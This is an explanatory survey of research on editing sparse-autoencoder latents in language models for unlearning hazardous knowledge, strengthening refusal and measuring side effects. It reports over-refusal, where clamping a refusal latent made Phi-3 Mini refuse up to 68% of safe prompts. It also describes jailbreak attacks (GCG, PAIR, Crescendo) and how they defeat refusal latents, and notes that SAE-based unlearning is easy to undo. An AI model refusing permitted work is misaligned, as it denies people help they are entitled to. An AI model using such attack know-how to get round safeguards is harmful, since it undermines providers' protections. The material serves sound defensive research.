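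An ablation supports this explanation. Clamping the latents that DSG selects only where they were active reduced MMLU accuracy at high strengths, while the input gate kept it above 99% with similar or better forgetting. The selection method also helped, lowering WMDP-Bio accuracy by 8% on average compared with choosing latents by how often they are active. But switching to the input gate also meant clamping inactive latents in flagged inputs. The ablations do not include a version of DSG that clamps only active latents within flagged inputs, which would separate these two changes.

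The MMLU scores may also make the gate look more precise than it is. In the biology test, the retained questions came from history, geography, computer science and human aging. Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology for the cybersecurity test, so neither test includes the school subject closest to the forgotten one. In the biology test, DSG's only losses were in human aging, which is probably the nearest of the four. A version of DSG that used 20 latents found by searching their descriptions for "Biology" still beat RMU and the older clamp, though such latents would probably fire on harmless biology too.

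MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, is a harder test of precision. One part requires the model to forget the text of the Harry Potter books but keep what it learned from a fan wiki about them. DSG reduced the score for knowledge of the books from 33.90 to 1.79, while the score for the wiki rose from 35.28 to 37.10. Verbatim recall of the books fell less, from 15.80 to 8.73. So the gate can separate texts on the same subject, though perhaps by style or format as much as by content.

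Using the share of active tokens, instead of their number, makes the threshold less dependent on text length. Muhamed and colleagues compared the two measures by the total variation distance between datasets, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance between WikiText and MMLU, which the gate should treat alike, was 0.38 with shares and 0.88 with counts. The distance between WikiText and WMDP-Bio, which the gate should separate, was 0.90 with shares and 0.41 with counts.

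The share of tokens that activate a chosen latent, ρ, varies more for short inputs. If each token activates one independently with probability 0.05, ρ has a standard deviation of about 0.05 for a 20-token input and 0.01 for a 500-token one, so short harmless inputs would cross the threshold more often. A short hazardous passage in a long harmless document could also leave ρ below the threshold, though a token gate would still edit that passage.

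### Why negative values work where zero fails

Ablation had no visible effect in the bat example, and the simplest explanation is that the edit was too small to flip the answer. The latent never exceeded 10.88 on WMDP-Bio text, so ablation could move the activation by at most 10.88 units along the latent's decoder direction, and by less on most tokens. Clamping the latent to −20 moves the activation by 20 to 31 units.

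Ablation can also leave part of the concept in other latents or in the reconstruction error. Clamping the latent to a moderate negative value may remove that remainder, but a very large negative value may just disrupt the model by producing activations that rarely or never occur on ordinary text.

The evidence favors different explanations in different cases. The direction of the edit mattered in Gemma 2 2B, and clamping latents unrelated to biology did not give the same clean result in the bat example. Generic disruption would predict neither result. But random directions worked just as well in the older Gemma, and Refusal Clamp succeeded by moving a latent unrelated to biology. At strengths of −300 or −500, disruption seems the more likely explanation.

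Even at −20, the model chose C in the bat example with a probability above 0.99. This does not look like forgetting, because a model that had lost the relevant knowledge should not strongly favor one option. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying knowledge, which should lead to guessing, and replacing it, which should lead to a consistent wrong answer. They leave open which is easier to achieve or more desirable. Accuracy cannot distinguish the two, since a model that guesses, one that always answers "A" and one that produces nonsense when the prompt contains a virus name can all score close to 25%.

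These edits leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the SAE gets the original back. The method is therefore useful only where a provider controls access, and even then fine-tuning can weaken the protection. When Muhamed and colleagues trained the model on the WMDP-Bio test questions and applied DSG afterwards, accuracy rose slowly over ten epochs, while an RMU model without DSG recovered much faster.

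The suppressed knowledge can also remain in the model while the clamp is in place. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that the correct answers were still almost fully recoverable from the model's internal state after this kind of clamp.

### Detecting with latents, without clamping them

If latents mainly serve to detect a topic, they don't need to be clamped afterwards. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) use them only for detection, in a method called ARIA. For each latent, ARIA records the share of tokens on which the latent has been active, its highest value so far, and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. A linear classifier combines these numbers into a score. If the score passes a threshold set using retain data, the system answers "I don't know". Otherwise the model continues unchanged.

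On WMDP-Cyber, this reduced accuracy from about 32% to 0% in two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points. "I don't know" always counts as wrong, while a model that picks an option at random is right a quarter of the time, so a score of zero does not mean better forgetting than DSG's 27%. The paper compares refusing with RMU and other fine-tuning methods, so it doesn't show whether refusing works better than clamping.

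Another of its tests shows that refusing to answer is very different from forgetting. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, compares the edited model with one that never saw the data to be forgotten. Its forget quality score is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models, so a high score means that they are hard to tell apart. ARIA scored 0.01%. The four fine-tuning methods scored higher but also did badly, with scores between 1.38% and 3.66%.

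Li and colleagues traced several of ARIA's false alarms on MMLU to latents for the style of a response. One was active on openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget data but have no particular connection to cybersecurity. DSG also selects latents by comparing forget and retain data, so it could pick up similar cues. This is hard to notice on multiple-choice tests if the forget and retain questions differ in style as well as subject.

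Researchers who work on image generators face the same choice. According to *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), SAeUron multiplies the latents of an unwanted concept by negative numbers, so it needs no separate gate. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead uses latents to find the parts of an image that contain the concept, and replaces the activations there with those from concept-free parts of the same image. Because the model itself produced the replacements, this avoids the unnatural values that a large negative clamp creates. Text has no equally simple substitute, because replacing one token's activation with another's usually changes the meaning of the sentence.

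## Strengthening a behaviour whose latents are silent

Editing a latent only where it is active can work for unlearning, because text about viruses, for example, activates latents for viruses. It often fails when the goal is to strengthen a behaviour. Suppose a chat model is about to comply with a harmful request and we want it to refuse. If the refusal latent is inactive on every token, a gated clamp has no effect unless the model later happens to write something that activates the latent. A gated edit can therefore prolong or intensify a behaviour, but it can't start one.

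Lowering the gate's threshold doesn't help, because the SAE has already set the latent to exactly zero. If a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's safety training) works by keeping refusal latents inactive, it also keeps the gate closed. The editor can instead steer every token, open the gate on a different signal, or limit the share of tokens the edit applies to.

### A refusal latent clamped on every token

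O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of always-on steering in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that had already had extensive safety training. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents and k = 32 on the residual stream after the sixth layer, then clamped one latent on every token and added the reconstruction error back.

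To find the latent, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded the latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, which numbered fewer than 100. They clamped candidates to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts in which many of the unsafe ones are disguised as role play or research. Several latents raised the refusal rate, and latent 22373 did so most consistently. Clamping another latent that was active in the same refusal made the model talk about Western philosophy. They therefore needed the trial clamps to identify which of the active latents cause refusals.

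| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent 22373 clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent 22373 clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

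The refusal rates are for Wild Guard. The multi-turn attack, Crescendo, leads the model towards a harmful answer over several exchanges. GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems.

Without steering, the model refused unsafe prompts 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. The difference was 50 points with the clamp at 10 and 28 points at 12. The clamp therefore made the model more likely to refuse both kinds of prompt, without making its refusals more selective. With the safety instruction, the difference was 51 points. The instruction also barely changed benchmark scores and stopped more multi-turn attacks than either clamp.

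The losses on MMLU and GSM8K seem to come from always-on clamping in general. Excessive refusal does not explain them, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the steered model picked option C far more often than any other. Clamping the philosophy latent also hurt the benchmark scores, sometimes more than clamping the refusal latent did. In one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Such general damage fits the formula for a clamp, which moves the activation farthest where the latent is silent. A refusal latent is presumably silent on nearly every token of a maths problem.

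The same approach worked somewhat better on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A clamp at 2.5 raised the refusal rate from 60% to 80% on unsafe Wild Guard prompts and from 3% to 12% on safe ones, so the difference between the two rates grew. But accuracy still fell from 68% to 59% on MMLU and from 79% to 61% on GSM8K.

The best results came from weak clamps used against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attacks. GCG searches for a string of characters that, when appended to a harmful request, makes the model begin its reply with agreement. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that such strings suppress the refusal latents. They clamped latent 22373 and a second refusal latent to 6, and the attack's success rate fell from 54% to 3%. MMLU accuracy dropped by seven points and GSM8K accuracy by less than one.

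However, they had optimised the strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who knows about the clamp might find strings that work better. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies, was harder to stop. It still succeeded 82% of the time with latent 22373 clamped to 6, compared with 91% without steering. Only the clamp at 12, which ruined the benchmark scores, reduced this to 10%.

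O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a prompt classifier to determine when to clamp, and ran an initial study of this. Because the classifier responds to the request, it can trigger the edit while the refusal latent is still inactive. Dynamic SAE Guardrails similarly gates whole inputs for unlearning, but it relies on active latents to do so.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Even if a latent is active on the right tokens, editing it there may not have the intended effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input latents, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output latents, which mainly make the model more likely to write particular words next. They score each latent on both roles.

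Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens. Arad and colleagues obtain it by passing the latent's decoder direction straight through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, a technique called the logit lens. This shows which tokens the direction would favour if no further layers followed.

The input score is calculated from 20 to 100 sentences in which the latent is strongly active. It is the share of these sentences in which the token with the highest activation is on the latent's list. For example, a latent that is most active on the word "primary" and whose list contains variants of that word gets a high input score.

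The output score needs only one edited forward pass. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add ten times the largest latent value on that prompt to the latent under test. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p,

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is close to 1 for any token with an appreciable probability. In practice, then, the score is roughly how much the edit raises the probability of the best token on the list.

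Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and latents in the layers between had low scores on both. Few latents scored high on both.

Two latents from the 2B model illustrate the difference. The "primary" latent, in layer 8, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model complete "She saw" as a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

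The "primary" latent apparently represents which word the model has just read. Raising it makes the model continue as if it had read a different word. This happens even with some latents that have high scores for both roles. Raising one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

The selection rule drops latents whose output score is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents, and the remaining ones added about 0.4 listed tokens per 20-token continuation to an average of 0.5 to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random had no significant effect. This test is somewhat circular because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list.

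Wu and colleagues' benchmark, on which adding and clamping had scored poorly, is a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement on it with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, but part of the improvement comes from the baseline.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, unfiltered, in the new experiment | 0.293 | 0.387 |
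| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Within the new experiment, filtering improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31. The rest of the difference from the original results may come from a new sample of instructions or from unreliable scoring by the language model. The filtered averages also seem to cover only the concepts whose latents passed, which makes the comparison with other methods more favorable to SAEs. Users still have no good latent for a concept whose latent fails the test.

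The output score can also miss useful latents, because it measures the effect on particular words immediately after the edit. The refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini changed a whole pattern of behaviour, but it was in the sixth layer, where output scores are typically near zero. Testing a latent on the actual task, as O'Brien and colleagues did, takes longer but doesn't depend on a list of words.

Because input and output latents differ, a latent's activity on a token is weak evidence that an edit there will work. A gate on the "primary" latent would open on the right word, but the edit would then make the model write "school". A gate on the hair latent would presumably open when the model was already about to mention hair, which is when strengthening is needed least. An alternative is to gate on an input latent and edit an output latent. The "Refusal Clamp" from the unlearning experiments had this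 structure, though its latents were not chosen by these scores.

### Steering a random share of the tokens

If no latent marks the tokens that need editing, a simple alternative is to choose them by chance. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, built a steering vector v by adding up the decoder directions of the ten latents whose average values rise most on text with the target behaviour, and scaling the sum to length one. Their edit is

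x' = x + m α v,

where α is the strength and m is 1 on steered tokens and 0 on the others. Ordinary steering sets m to 1 everywhere. Stochastic Token Steering (STS) sets it to 1 with probability p, independently for each token. A variant, Stochastic Block Steering, makes one random draw per text and, with probability p, steers all of the first 32 or 64 tokens.

Editing Sparse Autoencoder Latents tested both rules on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the model continued toxic prompts and the edit was meant to make the continuation less toxic. In two others, the model continued neutral text and the edit was meant to add fear or sadness. In these emotion tasks, the edit had to strengthen something absent from the prompt. The baselines were no steering, steering every token, and a carefully written instruction.

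On Llama, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. For the emotions, steering 70% of the tokens achieved over 75% of the full effect. Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that most of the edits in ordinary steering are redundant. The toxicity result supports this, but the emotion figures are close to what would be expected if the effect were proportional to the number of steered tokens. STS did better than the written instruction in five of the six combinations of model and task, all except sadness on Gemma.

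Steering half the tokens may also have been enough for toxicity because the full edit was stronger than necessary. In one published example, the unsteered continuation had a toxicity probability of 0.17. Steering half the tokens brought it below 0.0001, as did steering every token, so further edits could barely lower it further.

Block steering was weaker at the same p. For fear on Llama with p = 0.5, STS raised the emotion's probability about twice as much as steering a 32-token block did. But STS also edits more tokens. In a generated text of 128 tokens, it steers about 64 on average, while the block rule averages only 16 because it steers 32 tokens in half the texts and none in the rest. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that when both rules edit the same number of tokens, the better one depends on the task.

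Text quality fell steadily as p rose. On Gemma, both perplexity (how improbable the text is under another language model) and the share of repeated phrases were highest when every token was steered. The best steering strength rose as p fell, so steering fewer tokens partly means replacing many small edits with fewer large ones. The main comparison kept the strength fixed, so a lower p also reduced the total amount of steering. A comparison of text quality at the same behavioural effect would be needed to show that skipping tokens is better than steering all of them more gently.

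The results are evidence against Morise's conclusion that steering needs to act on every token. For example, once the text contains a frightened sentence, that sentence can lead the model to continue in the same way without further edits.

### Choosing tokens with a probe

*Right Token, Right Time*, a follow-up by largely the same team, keeps the share of steered tokens fixed and varies only which tokens are steered. It includes a control that earlier gating experiments lacked, which is to steer the same number of tokens chosen at random.

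Its simpler rule, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each activation already points towards the desired behaviour:

s = x · u.

The probe u is the steering direction v to strengthen a behaviour and −v to suppress it. CFP steers a token if its score s = u · x is at or below a threshold, which the researchers calibrate so that the rule picks a share p of the tokens. For example, if four tokens score 2, 12, 25 and 31 and p is one half, CFP edits the tokens that score 2 and 12, which are farthest from the target.

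When strengthening a behaviour, CFP edits where the behaviour is weakest, which is nearly the reverse of an active-only gate. For suppression, the same rule with its sign reversed edits where the unwanted behaviour is strongest, much as an active-only gate would. The projection can rank tokens on which the latent is silent, because it varies from token to token while the latent's own value is zero on all of them. The gate also doesn't need the SAE's encoder while the model runs, because u is a fixed vector.

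CFP considers each token by itself. Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) also takes account of how the text has gone so far. It standardises the projection to ŝ, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on calibration text, and compares it with a target s*:

e_t = s* − ŝ_t

ē_t = (1 − β) ē_{t−1} + β e_t

p_t = p_0 + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here e_t is the shortfall on the current token and ē_t is a running average of recent shortfalls. CLABS steers token t with probability p_t, and the constant p_0 keeps the overall share of steered tokens on budget. This is a proportional–integral controller, the kind of feedback rule used in thermostats and cruise control, except that shortfalls count for less as they get older.

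The published settings are κ_p = 1, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.2, so the average covers roughly the last five tokens. A shortfall of one standard deviation immediately adds 1 to the probability. The memory term adds another 0.2 if the shortfall persists, but only about 0.02 if it alternates with equally large surpluses. CLABS therefore reacts more to a lasting shortfall than to a brief one, but the current token affects the probability far more than the history does.

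*Right Token, Right Time* also contains a proof that the feedback loop is stable, meaning that the rule won't swing ever more widely between too much and too little steering. The proof assumes that a fixed fraction φ of the alignment carries over to the next token and that each edit raises it by a fixed amount g. A sufficient condition for stability is

0 ≤ φ − g κ_p < 1 and g κ_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − g κ_p) / β.

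With the published settings, this mainly requires that g be no larger than φ. But the proof covers only tokens for which p_t lies strictly between 0 and 1. One standard deviation is enough to move p_t across that whole range, so p_t is probably 0 or 1 for more than half the tokens.

The experiments used the same models and targets as before. One competing rule chose tokens to steer at random. The others chose tokens where the model's next-word prediction was uncertain (high entropy), tokens where that uncertainty had just risen, or tokens that the SAE reconstructed well. For every rule, the share of tokens steered stayed within four percentage points of the budget.

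CFP and CLABS changed behaviour more than the other rules in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of random choice or the entropy rules. On the emotion tasks, CLABS achieved 89 to 92% of the full effect while editing about half the tokens. The effects of all the rules converged as the budget grew, because nearly every token was then edited.

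The researchers also steered Gemma 2 2B towards fear while it answered ordinary instructions, and had two language models compare each answer with the unsteered one. Every rule in the table has a budget of one half, except the rule that steers every token.

| Rule | Perplexity | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | – | – |
| Instruction in the prompt | 24.1 | 50.3% | 48.1% |
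| Every token | 48.6 | 38.4% | 39.6% |
| Random tokens | 33.1 | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| High entropy | 31.9 | 42.6% | 45.7% |
| Rise in entropy | 33.5 | 38.2% | 40.7% |
| Low reconstruction error | 30.2 | 47.3% | 47.1% |
| CFP | 27.1 | 46.9% | 46.8% |
| CLABS | 25.4 | 44.6% | 46.2% |

CLABS and CFP kept the text most fluent, but the judges rated CFP and the reconstruction-error rule about equally. A plain instruction did better than all of them on both measures, but it affected behaviour less, except at the smallest budgets.

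When the same test used the direction for reducing toxicity, the judges preferred answers steered with CFP or CLABS to the unsteered ones at every budget. With half the tokens steered, perplexity was 24.5 for CFP and 23.9 for CLABS, compared with 30.2 for random choice and 41.2 for steering every token. This comparison may overstate the probe's advantage. If the probe's threshold came from continuations of toxic prompts, it would trigger steering less often on harmless instructions, and the text would stay closer to the original simply because fewer tokens were edited. That would be useful in practice, but the budgets would no longer be equal.

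Edits can also differ in size when the budgets are equal. After each edit, a safeguard keeps the activation's component along v between 0 and 40. On Gemma, the strength for the emotions was 30, so a token that started at 25 could move by only 15, while one that started at 2 moved by the full 30. CFP picks tokens that start low, so it may steer more with the same number of edits.

A further experiment tested the two parts of CLABS, the history and the current token, separately. On Gemma, with half the tokens steered, a rule without feedback reduced toxicity by 0.12. Feedback from the history alone reduced it by 0.15, from the current token alone by 0.21, and from both by 0.24, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. The current token alone therefore gave three quarters of the gain from feedback.

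### When the model corrects its own output

Steering a silent latent pushes the model towards text that doesn't fit the prompt, and the model sometimes returns to the prompt by itself. McKenzie and colleagues saw Llama 3.3 70B interrupt itself while they were steering it with latents unrelated to the question. To find such latents, they recorded the 100 most active latents in the model's unsteered answers to each of 38 "explain how" prompts and excluded them. They also excluded latents whose descriptions scored below the median for concreteness, because it is hard to tell when an answer has drifted towards something like "polite rejection". They drew latents at random from the remaining half or so and added those latents' decoder directions on every token.

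In one example, the model was asked how to calculate probabilities while a latent for body positions was steered. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100 and the second scored 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics, so the steering was still having an effect.

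Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. The behaviour doesn't depend on SAE latents, since vectors that McKenzie and colleagues derived from random Wikipedia articles produced successful corrections in 3.6% of answers, about the same as the 3.8% with latents. Restarts were most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated one, because weaker steering left little to correct and stronger steering made the text incoherent. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

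The model can do this without detecting the edit in its activations, because reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginnings of off-topic answers as if it had written them, and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Continued steering made corrections rarer and less successful. The steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer.

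The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. For 447 corrected answers, the researchers scored the text's relevance while steering continued. Text after a natural correction scored 54.5. When they gave the model an equally long on-topic opening from an unsteered answer, its continuation scored 30.4, and with no opening it scored 8.7. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger cue than an ordinary on-topic passage, or from a process inside the model that counteracts the steering.

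These results suggest a possible drawback of steering only some tokens. If the model corrects itself more often and more successfully once steering stops, then editing only the opening of a text, or weakening the edit as the text goes on, could give it more opportunity to undo the change. This would not have shown up in either study of token choice, because both used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, whose instruction-tuned versions corrected themselves in fewer than 1% of steered answers.

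## Measuring side effects

Steering for one behaviour can damage another, as when O'Brien and colleagues lowered maths scores by steering a refusal latent. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, define a side effect as a loss in another behaviour that one wants to keep. This excludes harmless changes, but also any loss that nobody has thought to test for. For example, when they steered Gemma 3 4B to be more willing to accept correction, it complied with 42% of harmful requests from three safety datasets. The rate was 14% when they steered inside a sparse replacement, trained to protect safety behaviour, for part of one layer. Much of the harmful compliance was therefore probably a side effect, and testing only the willingness to accept correction would have missed it.

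### The runs to compare

A full test runs the same prompts through several versions of the model.

| Run | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unedited model | – | – |
| 2. SAE in place, no edit | Run 1 | The effect of the SAE itself |
| 3. The gated edit | Run 2 | Everything the edit does, intended or not |
| 4. A random latent, edited on the same tokens at matched strength | Run 3 | Whether it matters which latent one edits |
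| 5. The same edit without the gate | Run 3 | The effect of editing tokens where the latent is inactive |
| 6. The same edit on equally many random tokens | Run 3 | Whether it matters which tokens one edits |

With an error-preserving edit, runs 1 and 2 should agree up to rounding, so a larger difference suggests a mistake in the code. If the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, using run 2 as the baseline excludes the effect of omitting the reconstruction error, though a user of the edited model would still experience that effect.

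A clamp edits active tokens the same way with or without the gate, so on a fixed text, any difference between runs 3 and 5 comes from the edits to inactive tokens. When the model generates its own text, the two versions soon produce different words, and only whole answers can be compared.

All these comparisons can mislead if one version is weaker. In *Right Token, Right Time*, GPT-5 mini chose steered answers over unsteered ones most often (58.6% of the time) when the researchers steered the 20% of tokens with the most uncertain predictions. But that rule also changed the target behaviour less than almost any other, so the steering had little effect for GPT-5 mini to penalise. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) recommend adjusting the strengths of two edits until they have the same intended effect, then comparing the damage. They also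 recommend comparing the effects of the edits when both change the activation by the same amount. They warn that this second comparison can still be unfair if one edit acts in a single layer and the other spreads the same total change over all layers.

### Random controls

A random latent is usually inactive, so a control that edits only where that latent is active would change almost nothing. The control has to edit where the original latent is active, as in the random-direction control that Farrell and colleagues used for unlearning. Both edits should also move the activation the same distance, which requires correcting for any difference in the lengths of the decoder directions.

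Even a random direction can change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The intended directions shifted it by 18 to 34 points relative to that control, so the main finding held, but a smaller effect might not have.

The kind of damage matters as well as the amount. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three latents related to introspection together in a small Qwen3 model, then moved the activations about as far along random directions. Suppressing the latents filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions, but the random directions reduced the text's lexical diversity by about a third. Suppressing any one of the three latents had not impaired ordinary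 tasks such as recipes, so testing latents one at a time can miss the side effects of editing them together.

One random draw is not enough because random directions differ. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors of matched length and reports how much the results vary between them. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares dense steering vectors with three controls, using 20 draws for each. The strictest control scales each random vector until it disturbs predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. The steering vectors still changed the target behaviour much more than these controls, which had almost no effect.

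Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, show how much steering can depend on which latents are selected. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B with 100 latents at a time to make text less toxic, to make it more positive, or to make the model rely on a supplied document over its memory. The usual method ranks latents by how much they differ between examples with and without the target behaviour, then takes the top 100. Liu and colleagues instead kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of their 32 random draws steered better than the original top 100.

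These sets were only half random, and the experiment measured steering success, not side effects. But it shows that a control drawn from plausible candidates can work as well as the chosen latents, or better. Such a control tests whether the exact ranking matters. Testing whether any latent would have worked requires drawing from the whole SAE. The number of random sets matters for both controls, because if the choice of latents made no difference, the chosen set would beat a single random set half the time but would beat all 32 only about once in 33 times.

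### What each measure misses

**Added loss on ordinary text** is the increase in cross-entropy when the edited model predicts existing text. It takes little compute to measure, but improvements on some tokens can cancel out damage on others. For example, Zeng and colleagues' reconstructions lowered the loss while moving the predictions far from the originals. For a gated edit, a small added loss may also mean that the text rarely triggered the edit.

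**Benchmark accuracy** has the same problem with gates. It is also coarse, because a multiple-choice score changes only when the model's top answer changes. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and every other option stays below 0.4, the score stays the same. Luo and colleagues combine MMLU with GSM8K, where an error in any of several steps can make the final answer wrong, and with XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

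**Fluency** scores are meant to catch damage to longer text, but common versions miss some of it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which the usual checks for loops and abnormal length flagged none of the answers, although lexical diversity had fallen to a third of its normal level. *Right Token, Right Time* therefore also reports distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences in a text that are distinct. Steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity on every token lowered distinct-2 from 0.91 to 0.68. Steering only half the tokens lowered it to 0.81 when the researchers chose them at random and to 0.89 when they chose those least aligned with the target.

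Incoherent text can even improve the score for the intended behaviour. Liu and colleagues saw one method do abnormally well at making Llama 2 7B less toxic because the model had stopped producing meaningful text, and meaningless text is rarely toxic. Luo and colleagues found the opposite error, in which a safety classifier labelled incoherent answers as harmful. They therefore count an answer as harmful only if it is also coherent, and they check the main results with a second classifier.

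**KL divergence** compares the whole next-token distribution before and after the edit:

KL = Σ p(w) log (p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of token w without and with the edit. It detects changes that leave the top answer the same, and gains cannot cancel losses. But it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, or intended ones from side effects, so it is most useful on prompts that the edit should leave alone. The two distributions also have to follow the same text, which means that the measure misses how small changes add up while the edited model is writing.

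**Changes in latents at later layers** can reveal effects that have not yet reached the output. To measure these changes, one encodes a later layer's activations with a second SAE and counts the latents whose values have changed. The count misses any changes that fall in that SAE's reconstruction error. It also includes intended changes, since an edit that makes the model write about bridges should change later latents for bridges.

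### How an average can hide the damage from a gated edit

Suppose a test set has 10,000 tokens of harmless text, and the gate opens by mistake on 50 of them. On those tokens the edit adds 2 to the loss, which reduces the probability of the correct next token to about 14% of its former value. For simplicity, suppose the other tokens are unaffected. A second, much weaker edit has no gate and adds 0.01 to the loss on every token, which lowers the probability of each correct token by 1%.

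| Average added loss over | Gated edit | Weak edit on every token |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The 50 tokens where the gate opens | 2 | 0.01 |
| The other 9,950 tokens | 0 | 0.01 |

The two edits have the same overall average, although the first ruins 50 predictions and the second has a barely noticeable effect. The 99th percentile would not show the damage either, because the gate opens on only half a percent of tokens, which makes that percentile zero for the gated edit.

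Averaging within each text first helps somewhat. Yu and colleagues do this with KL divergence so that long answers don't count for more than short ones. If all 50 tokens are in one text of 100 tokens, and the other nine texts in the test set have 1,100 tokens each, the average for the short text is 1 and the average over texts is 0.1. This is ten times the average over tokens, but it still doesn't show that all the damage was in one text.

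It is better to report side effects separately for tokens where the gate opens, along with how often it opens. Later tokens in the same text need their own group because, in a real model, they can attend to the edited ones. Texts where the gate never opens are useful only for checking that nothing changes. The test set should therefore include plenty of harmless text close to the target concept, such as ordinary medical questions for an edit meant to suppress knowledge of bioweapons.

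### Duan's measurements on 1,200 latents

Duan measured side effects for 300 latents in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. He added each latent's decoder direction, with a coefficient of 1.0, at the final token of 48-token passages from WikiText and recorded two kinds of change.

The first is the change in the model's logits, the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities. Write Δ_i for this change in context i and Δ̄ for its average over all contexts. The latent's stability is

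S = average over contexts of |cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)|.

The measure is 1 if the edit always changes the logits along the same line, and lower if the effect depends on the context. Because it uses an absolute value, an edit with exactly opposite effects in different contexts can still count as stable. Duan also computes a signed version, which penalizes such reversals.

The second measure, collateral spread, uses an SAE one to four layers later. Duan counts how many of a fixed panel of frequently active latents there change by more than 0.05, and averages this count over contexts. He divides the average by the average length of Δ_i, so that a latent isn't penalized merely for having a strong effect. In GPT-2, a typical edit changed 12 to 15 later latents and moved the logits by a distance of about 3.5 to 3.8, for a ratio of roughly 3.5 to 4. The measure counts every change in a later latent as collateral,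 including changes that carry the intended effect. A latent that disturbs many unrelated logits can also score well, because this lengthens Δ_i and lowers the ratio.

For each latent, the tests used 16 contexts where it was most active, 16 random contexts, and 16 where it was weak or inactive. On average, the latents were active at the final token of only 1 to 2% of contexts, so they must have been inactive in nearly all the random ones. About two thirds of the tests therefore added a latent's direction in contexts where the latent was weak or inactive.

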